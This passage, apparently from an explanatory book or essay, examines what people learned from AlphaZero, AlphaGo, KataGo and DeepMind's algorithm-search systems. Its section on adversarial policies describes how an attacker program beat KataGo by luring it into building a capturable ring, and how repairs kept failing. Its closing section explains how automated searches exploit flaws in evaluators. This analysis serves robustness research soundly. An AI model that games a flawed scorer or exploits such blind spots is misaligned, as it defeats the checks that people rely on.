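All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but calculating it from those rises and falls gives at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error.

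A bigger problem is that the researchers describe no control group that took both tests without the lesson in between, or that studied random AlphaZero positions instead. The players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that elite players are less open to such priming because they already search for unusual ideas. That is plausible, but repeating the comparison they ran on the student program would have addressed it much better. With four puzzles per concept, differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems about right.

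The players' comments are in some ways more convincing than the scores. In one puzzle a grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, which makes up for the apparent waste of time. In one line White can then sacrifice the queen and come out better, which would lose without the pawn on h6. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move to g5 clever because it provokes h6, and explained how White could use the pawn as a target. On this concept the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

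Another lesson failed to help a grandmaster, who correctly advanced a pawn in phase 1 to gain space instead of winning back material, but missed a similar idea in phase 3. Schut and colleagues report that players in phase 3 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. The researchers suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even after learning the concept.

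Like Thompson's endgame program, AlphaZero treats all draws alike, so its move may be wrong for a human player. In one endgame it forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew without risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong.

### Explanations in words and actual reasons

The grandmasters learned from examples, with no description of the concepts. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and their own descriptions are tentative. If the players did learn the concepts, they understood them well enough to use them elsewhere, but perhaps not well enough to explain them.

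Some programs try to explain chess moves in words. McGrath and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to train a program on comments that players have posted on forums. Such a program learns what people tend to say about moves, which may not be true of the move in question. The other approach, used by the software DecodeChess, starts with an engine's search and mentions a concept only if the search shows that it affects the course of the game. A reader can test such a comment on the board, for instance by removing the supposed threat and seeing whether the move still works.

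A correct comment may explain why a move is good without explaining why the engine chose it. The explanation about the pawn on h6 is true regardless of what happened inside AlphaZero, and anyone can check it by comparing the position with and without that pawn. To find out whether AlphaZero chose the move for that reason, researchers would have to alter the idea inside the program and see whether its choice changed.

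Schut and colleagues strengthened the vectors inside AlphaZero's network for some strategic themes that people had already labelled. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had done best in earlier tests. They report no such experiment for the new concepts, so the evidence that AlphaZero acts on those is less direct.

A player who wants to improve may not care whether an explanation of a move matches the engine's actual reasons. It matters more to someone who wants to predict what the engine will do next, because those reasons may be much simpler than the explanation that satisfies people. If Seirawan was describing 37.Be4, his account of a refined defensive move may fit the position very well. But Deep Blue's log contains only scores and lines of play, and Deep Blue chose 37.Be4 because it scored five points higher than 37.Qb6.

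## AlphaGo's moves and what Go players learned from them

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one in Seoul. Researchers have large collections of professional games from before and after that match, so they can measure whether players who studied a much stronger opponent improved.

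In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures and removes a group by filling the last empty point next to it. Stones otherwise stay where they were placed. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts the number of possible games within the first seven moves at 94 quadrillion. Nobody can compute the best move for every position in a game this large, so players judge most positions by experience.

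AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, as AlphaZero later did. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, whereas DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate strong players, using about 30 million moves from an online server, and then had it play against itself.

Few people foresaw even the result of the Seoul match. According to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, Lee reviewed AlphaGo's games against Fan and expected to win comfortably, but AlphaGo had trained further since those games. Google wrote afterwards that the score had surprised its own team.

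### Move 37

In the second game, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, answered with move 37, a stone diagonally next to Lee's on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, gives the opponent territory along the edge in return for strength towards the centre. Players traditionally thought that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gave away too much territory.

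The move puzzled the commentators at first. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called it "creative" and "unique". Another professional, An Younggil, found it "rare and intriguing" and also admired Lee's reply, which took Lee unusually long. Fan, who by then was advising the AlphaGo team, was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with Black's existing stones.

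Schut and colleagues, who taught AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters, give move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. But Fan appreciated the move within ten seconds, which suggests a smaller gap between human and machine knowledge. He probably had most of the knowledge he needed and lacked only the habit of considering such moves. Fan knew AlphaGo unusually well, though, so other players may have needed longer.

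Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", a figure that has become famous. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) explains that AlphaGo calculated the figure itself, so it is a program's estimate of how often people would choose the move, not a count from similar positions. Google DeepMind now gives it as the chance of the move "being used", which omits that the estimate is about human players. The figure also doesn't measure how good the move was. The board had about 325 empty points at the time, and strong players would almost never choose most of them, usually because those moves would be bad.

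The evidence that move 37 was good is weaker than the move's fame suggests. AlphaGo won the game, but one win by a much stronger player can't establish how much a particular move contributed. The win also came 174 moves later, and An thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Google DeepMind calls the move pivotal. In the tenth-anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that this single creative play showed that AI was ready for real scientific problems. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, and his claim is about what the move came to stand for.

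### Slack moves and real mistakes

Later in the same game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. An suggested that players should read such a slack-looking move as "a declaration of victory". Anyone who knew AlphaGo's goal could understand why it might play this way, even if they couldn't calculate the position.

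But some of AlphaGo's odd moves were bad. In the fifth game, it made a series of moves in one corner that threw away useful options and let Lee take the lead. Redmond suspected that it had missed a standard trick called the tombstone squeeze. Players learn to recognise this pattern, but it is hard to find by calculation because the sequence is long. AlphaGo still won the game. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that every strange move had a deep idea behind it would have been wrong here, as were those who looked for one behind Deep Blue's random rook move.

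### Lee's move 78

Lee lost the first three games and was losing the fourth when he placed a white stone between black stones in the centre, at move 78. Gu Li, another top professional, called it a "divine move" and admitted he had not seen it coming. Google put the chance of this move being played, too, at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves before resigning at move 180. The commentator David Ormerod suspected that the cause was a known weakness in the kind of search AlphaGo used. To save time, such a search explores continuations that look unpromising only briefly, so it can miss an unlikely move that matters. Ormerod wrote this before anyone had published an analysis of the program's calculations, but his explanation is consistent with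 the delay between the bad move and the drop in AlphaGo's estimate.

AlphaGo's reply to move 78 was a mistake, so its collapse doesn't prove that the move was sound. Players who have since examined the position with stronger programs generally report that the move should not have worked, because Black had a good answer. It was still an excellent practical choice for someone who was losing. In chess terms, Lee set a problem that his opponent failed to solve in time. *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match* (Nam, 2026), a report on an anniversary event in Seoul, names the dramatic win in game 4 as one of two things people still remembered about the match.

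### Measuring whether professionals improved

Players may believe they understand a move when they don't, so a better test is whether they play better after studying it. The largest study of this kind is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analysed 5,857,513 moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. As a judge they used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person. For each move they calculated

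quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the player's move),

with both win rates as KataGo's estimates in per cent. If KataGo's choice would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the move scores 97.

Quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier games in their collection. They measured novelty as 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50. Novelty had tended to fall as the stock of past games grew, but it jumped after superhuman programs appeared.

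They then compared the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves, adjusting for the player and the move number. The table gives averages calculated from their estimates, relative to other moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the others. They had been noticeably worse than other moves on average, and afterwards they were only slightly worse.

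### Copying and judgement

Professionals might simply have memorised what programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had become new, so players could hardly have memorised the answers, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
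- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. If players had been copying whole sequences from programs, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

This is good evidence that memorised sequences aren't the whole explanation. It is less useful for distinguishing judgement from subtler kinds of copying. A player may have learned a local pattern from a program and used it in a new position, or copied a different program whose choice KataGo ranks second. Using a pattern well in a new position takes some understanding of when it applies, but the tests can't measure how much.

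A natural experiment also suggests that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe an earlier study of Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service could have held players back in other ways, but the comparison makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation.

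Bilalić and colleagues also report research by Choi and others, who found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at about two points above its earlier level, with younger players gaining much more. AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public since March 2016, so seeing a stronger player's moves seems to have helped players much less than having a program at home where they could check any question about those moves, as a chess player does by trying out a rejected move.

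Copying played some part. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that professionals' moves have increasingly matched those chosen by programs similar to AlphaGo's successor over the past 300 years of games, with a steep increase since 2017. They suggest that people have been copying the programs' solutions and passing them on.

### How much the game changed

After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Gobet and Sala (2019) point out in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that this version lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. Ke may have been right about how far people were from perfect play, but his further remark that computers had shown people to be "completely wrong" is harder to defend.

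Beheim studied 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. He measured how much the mix of openings differed from one period to the next. The difference spiked in 2018 but soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Players had changed their openings far more in the early 20th century. Programs that learned without human games also arrived at many of the openings people already used, which suggests that centuries of human trial and error had found good ones.

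This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because players can keep the same first two moves and play the next 50 much better. Beheim's measure also compares each year with the one before, so its return to a low level means that openings stopped changing quickly. Players may have kept whatever they adopted in 2018.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied whole-board play in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. They repeated this to build a network of links between parts of the board. They measured tension as the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when one move can affect many unsettled areas at once.

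Tension in professional games rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and stayed high, close to the level in games between strong programs. Better play alone doesn't explain this, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. However, the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link it to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but even years later Crazy Stone needed a four- or five-stone handicap to beat top professionals, so it is hard to see why professionals would have imitated it. The spread of online play is at least as plausible an explanation. The claim in the paper's title that AI taught people to handle complexity also goes further than the evidence. Human error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while those of the programs seem to stay low. Professionals may have adopted a style that they can't yet play as well as the programs do.

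Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, was delighted that people had learned from its successors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes him and expresses the hope that this learning will speed up now that models can explain their moves in English. Players would still have to test such explanations on the board, as with comments on chess moves.

### A losing pattern that people could learn

KataGo's strength made it a reasonable judge of human play, but it had a serious weakness that nobody is known to have exploited in the three years after its release. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

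The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A human player would see the danger and make the ring safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched much more than it needed to beat any person. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is weak at Go and loses to amateurs.

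One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat anyone. He also beat another program, Leela Zero, though the attacker had won only 6% of its games against it. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

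This is strong evidence that he understood the idea, because he could use it in places where the program that discovered it mostly failed. Players can also explain it to novices, who quickly learn how to defend against it. But knowing how to exploit the weakness doesn't explain why KataGo has it. Wang and colleagues found that a few parts of the network respond differently to rings, which is only a clue to the cause.

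### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives the win rate of an attacker trained or adapted to beat each version.

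| Version of the defending program | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, training on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

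Every repair in the table failed against a new attacker, but the results don't show a trend because the attackers had different amounts of training. All six attacks used rings, in slightly different shapes. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the defending programs had to learn each one almost from scratch. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched further.

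The last row shows a test of one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might judge large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, and it was also vulnerable to rings. They suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds rings. The latest KataGo version they tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions are safer.

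The weakness also limits how far people can rely on KataGo to evaluate play. Its evaluations of professional games are probably sound on average, since rings of this kind are rare in normal play. But in a single unfamiliar position, a superhuman program's estimate of a 99% chance of winning may be badly wrong, and a person who knows the pattern may be able to see why.

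## Algorithms found by AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

An algorithm, a fixed procedure for computing something, is often easier to judge than a Go move by KataGo. A program can test whether an algorithm gives the right answers, while Go players have no exact test that would expose a mistake by KataGo. DeepMind has built three systems that search for algorithms and depend on programs to test them. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev (2023) for ways to sort short lists, and AlphaEvolve (2025) works on any problem where a program can score the solutions.

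People make three different claims about the results: that an algorithm is correct, that it runs faster in practice than the alternatives, and that no better one exists. The automatic check usually covers only correctness. Establishing speed requires timing the algorithm on real machines, and the result can change with the machine and the data. Proving that no better algorithm exists requires ruling out every alternative, which a search that stops at a good answer doesn't do.

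### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, you combine each row of A with each column of B. The top right entry of the result is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the other three entries have the same form, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven.

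Strassen's method multiplies sums and differences of entries. Two of his seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and adding them gives c₁₂:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
= a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
= a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels. This entry still takes two multiplications, so there is no saving yet. The saving comes from reusing the two products, the first in c₂₂ and the second in c₁₁.

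Strassen's method saves one multiplication out of eight, and the saving compounds because the entries can themselves be matrices. You can cut each 4 × 4 matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and apply it again inside each block product. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the usual method. For very large matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807, compared with n³ for the usual method. The order of multiplication matters for blocks, so every product in the scheme has to keep the factor from A on the left.

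### Checking a scheme by expanding it

The same expansion works for any scheme of this kind. Each product needs three lists of coefficients. The list u gives the amount of each entry of A in the first factor, v does the same for B, and w gives the amount of the product that goes into each entry of the result. With R products, the scheme is correct if

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + u₂(i)v₂(j)w₂(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k) = t(i, j, k)

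for every choice of i, j and k. Here t(i, j, k) is 1 if entry i of A times entry j of B belongs in entry k of the result, and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, a₁₁b₂₂ enters c₁₂ once with coefficient −1 and once with +1, which makes 0, as it should.

For 2 × 2 matrices there are 64 such sums, and eight of them have to equal 1. For 4 × 4 matrices there are 4,096, and 64 have to equal 1. A computer can check these sums almost instantly, and a patient person could do it by hand. Because the check compares formulas, it covers every pair of matrices at once, so the coefficients serve as a certificate that the algorithm is correct.

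In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for coefficients into a single-player game. The game starts from the table of all the values t(i, j, k), called a tensor. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses the lists u, v and w for one product and subtracts that product's contribution from the table. It loses a point per move and tries to reach a table of zeros. If it succeeds, the contributions add up to the original table, so every completed game gives a correct algorithm. The number of moves is the number of multiplications in that algorithm.

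AlphaTensor has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step in most cases of interest, compared with hundreds in Go. It uses the same combination of neural network and search as AlphaZero. Fawzi and colleagues also trained the network on five million puzzles that they made by choosing products at random and adding up their contributions. This takes simple arithmetic, but recovering the products from the finished table is very hard.

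### 47 multiplications, and then 95

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in about fifty years, but it works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An unwanted term therefore vanishes whenever it appears an even number of times. In ordinary arithmetic, two copies of a term add up to twice the term, so a scheme that relies on this cancellation fails. AlphaTensor's improvements for ordinary numbers were to other sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

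AlphaTensor also lowered the record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), two mathematicians in Austria, lowered it to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*. The title names AlphaTensor's scheme after the initials of its 13 human authors. Kauers and Moosbauer started from that scheme and transformed it step by step until they could remove one multiplication. They used the same technique to find another 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, starting from the ordinary method with 64.

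The check doesn't show whether a scheme uses the fewest possible multiplications. The scheme with 96 multiplications passes, even though theirs needs only 95. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, where 23 multiplications are enough, nobody knew the minimum in 2022. AlphaTensor also chose its coefficients from a small fixed set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it could miss better schemes, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge.

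In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor an extra reward for algorithms that ran quickly on a particular chip. It found algorithms that ran faster than the two-level version of Strassen's method on 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, although they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. The compiler could merge many of those additions. Algorithms tuned for one of the two chips in the experiment did less well on the other.

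### A pattern that people could prove

A list of 47 products gives no reason why 47 should be enough. In one case, though, Fawzi and colleagues did learn something general from AlphaTensor's output. A matrix is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign, as in this example:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −5 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |

AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix by a column of numbers, for sizes 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in the four solutions, extended it to every size n, and proved that it always works. Their algorithm takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For n = 10 that is 54, compared with 90 for multiplying every non-zero entry directly. They also showed that for large n no algorithm can do substantially better.

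After the search, human researchers saw the pattern, proved it correct and established that it is close to the best possible. Their proof covers every size, whereas the automatic check had covered four. They could also use the idea at sizes AlphaTensor had never attempted, which is a fair test of whether they understood it.

### Sorting three, four and five numbers

Programs that sort long lists usually divide them into shorter and shorter pieces, so they spend much of their time sorting pieces with only a few items. AlphaDev searched for better ways to sort these short pieces. It wrote programs in assembly language, where each instruction makes the processor do one small operation, such as copying a number or comparing two.

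In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) again set up the search as a game. AlphaDev builds a program one instruction at a time and earns a reward for sorting correctly and for keeping the program short or fast. The table compares the shortest programs it found with the best earlier ones.

| Items to sort | Earlier program | AlphaDev |
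|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

The researchers check a program that sorts three items by running it on every possible ordering. Testing usually can't prove that a program is correct, because there are too many inputs, but it can here. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains that these programs contain no fixed numbers and can only compare items and move them. Such a program handles the lists 3, 1, 2 and 30, 10, 20 in the same way, so if it sorts every ordering of 1, 2 and 3, it sorts any three numbers.

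Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, or 13 if ties are allowed. With ties, six numbers have 4,683 orderings and seven have 47,293. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues prove a theorem that lets them test only lists of zeros and ones. This reduces the work to 64 tests for six items and 128 for seven, but the check then also depends on the proof. Ullrich and Hack say that the usual theorem of this kind doesn't apply to programs that compare and move items in separate instructions, and they tested every ordering.

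AlphaDev also wrote a program that decodes numbers in one of Google's data formats about three times as fast as the existing program. The researchers scored candidates on 80 inputs covering common uses. A program can pass all 80 tests and still fail on another input, so this check gives much less assurance than the one for sorting.

### Why the shorter program works

AlphaDev saved an instruction in the three-item program with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. The program first puts the second and third numbers in order. Call the three numbers A, B and C at that point, so that B ≤ C. The older program then computes

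- min(A, B, C) for the first place,
- max(min(A, C), B) for the second,
- max(A, C) for the third.

AlphaDev's program computes min(A, B) for the first place and is otherwise the same as the original. Since B is no larger than C, the smallest of the three numbers must be A or B. With A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3, both versions give 1, 2, 3.

The shortcut fails if B is larger than C. For A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, it gives 2, 3, 2, losing the 1 and repeating the 2. This never happens in the whole program, because the first step has already put B and C in order. Anyone who copied the shortened step into another program would have to make sure that B was no larger than C there too.

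The programmer Justine, who maintains a library for the language C, ran into this difficulty. In the blog post *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), Justine describes mistaking DeepMind's published fragment for a complete sorting program and being puzzled when it failed. Justine then learned from a comment in the source code of LLVM, a project that makes widely used programming tools, that two of the items must already be in order. Justine translated the code into plain C and pointed to the instruction AlphaDev had dropped, which "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing".

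So people understand this result fully, can explain it in one sentence, and can use it elsewhere. In Justine's translation, the program for five items uses the swap move three times. Each use saves one instruction, which shortens the program from 46 instructions to 43. LLVM's C++ standard library uses this 43-instruction version because it led to more efficient C++ code than the 42-instruction version.

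### Faster on some machines

LLVM's programmers reviewed the new code before accepting it, so people could check it before anyone relied on it. It was the first change to this part of the library in over a decade, and Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day. They report an improvement of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Their supplement shows how much the improvement varied. The table gives the change in running time on two kinds of processor, and a minus sign means the new code was faster.

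| Items | Intel, whole numbers | Intel, decimals | ARM, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −64% | −69% | −58% |
| 5 | −71% | −71% | −61% |
| 16 | −9.1% | +2.1% | −4.6% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | +1.2% | −1.7% |

On the Intel processor, the new code made sorting long lists of decimal numbers slightly slower. For four items, AlphaDev's program is no shorter than the earlier one, yet the time fell by more than half, so the gain can't come from a shorter instruction sequence. The library's old code was probably slower because it contained branches, points where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next and loses time if the prediction is wrong. The new code avoids them, as the best human-designed programs already did.

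Other programmers got mixed results. Justine timed a sorting function with and without special routines for short lists, and it ran at 275 megabytes per second without them and 255 with them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, put AlphaDev's routines into quicksort, a standard method for long lists, and made it 1.5 times as fast on lists of 10,000 items that were already in order. In 2024 Amirreza Ashouri proposed a change to LLVM's version of the routines (*Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*) that makes the compiled program for three items one instruction shorter.

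The number of instructions is an unreliable guide to speed. Mankowitz and colleagues found that shorter programs were almost always faster when they had no branches. For programs with branches that sort lists of up to five items, the correlation between length and running time was −0.68, so shorter programs tended to be slower. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) wrote a straightforward C++ program that sorts three items and compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In six timing runs, AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer than Neri's.

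### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues reported that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three items. They said they had proved this by working through roughly 10³² programs, using shortcuts, in just over three days.

Neri answered with one program of 14 instructions and another of 15. The first repeats some of its instructions in a loop. The second has no loop but looks up each number's final place in a small table. AlphaDev worked with only a few kinds of instruction, and both of Neri's programs use others. The claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it was therefore false, though a narrower claim about AlphaDev's own instructions may still be true.

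Ullrich and Hack's results support the narrower claim. On an ordinary laptop, they found all the shortest programs for sorting three items with AlphaDev's instructions. Each has 11 instructions, or 17 including the three that read the numbers from memory and the three that write them back. For four items, they ruled out every program with 19 instructions, proving that the minimum is 20, or 28 including reading and writing. AlphaDev did not improve on the earlier program for four items because no shorter one exists with these instructions.

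A reader can confirm that a 17-instruction program works by running it on a few lists. No similarly quick check can confirm that 16 instructions are too few, so the reader has to either repeat the search or trust both the program that ran it and the justification for skipping each case it skipped.

### Language models as the source of ideas

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each played a game that researchers had designed for one kind of problem. FunSearch, another DeepMind system, used a language model to write and improve programs, which made it easier to apply to new problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists two of its results. The first was a program that builds unusually large cap sets, sets of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. A computer can check every group of three points, so the result is certain. The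 second was a better rule of thumb for packing items into as few bins as possible. Tests of such a rule measure its performance only on the chosen examples, and it may do worse on others.

AlphaEvolve extended this approach. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and usually writes the evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model changes some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the process repeats. Unlike AlphaTensor's game, this process doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring solution is correct, because that depends entirely on the evaluator.

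### From 49 to 48

Matrix multiplication has a good evaluator because the expansion check is exact. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications instead of 49. The scheme needs complex coefficients (numbers of the form x + yi, where i² = −1), but it works for matrices of ordinary numbers as well as complex ones. The saving compounds when a program applies the scheme repeatedly. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which allow six rounds, it comes to about 12% of the multiplications.

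Researchers soon improved on AlphaEvolve's algorithm. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced the rounding errors. The version without complex numbers works in any arithmetic where you can divide by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0 and the record is still 47 multiplications.

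A scheme with few multiplications may need many additions. The first version of the ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ scheme without complex numbers needed 315 additions and other simple operations. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reported in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* that they had reduced this to 204 by searching through equivalent forms of the scheme for one with a simpler structure. In the form they chose, the instructions for preparing the left-hand matrix also work for the right-hand one, apart from some reordering and changes of sign.

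Even so, the improved scheme rarely saves work. For large n, it takes about 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations, while a standard form of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.8074. The new scheme has a smaller exponent but a larger constant, so it needs fewer operations only when n exceeds about a million, and few people multiply matrices that large. Dumas and colleagues also describe versions that first convert the matrices into another form, with constants of about 5.67 for the new scheme and 5 for Strassen's. This lowers the threshold to around 4,500, not counting the conversion. These are operation counts, and actual running times also depend on the hardware.

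Researchers could make these improvements without explaining why 48 multiplications are enough. They could change the scheme in ways they knew would keep it correct, then expand it again to make sure. They learned a good deal about its structure and could use it more effectively, but they did not learn why it exists. The check also leaves open whether 47 multiplications might be enough for ordinary numbers.

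### Evaluators with mistakes in them

An automated search can turn a small mistake in an evaluator into a false discovery. It tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores best, so if one kind of wrong answer gets a high score, the search tends to find it. The program that learned to beat KataGo with rings of stones similarly found positions that KataGo misjudged.

Tolerance for rounding errors is one such mistake. Suppose you want to compute x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ with as few multiplications as possible. The obvious method takes three, and no exact method of this kind takes fewer. But suppose the evaluator accepts answers that are very slightly off. A candidate can then choose a tiny number e and use only two products:

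p = x₀y₀
q = (x₀ + ex₁)(y₀ + ey₁)

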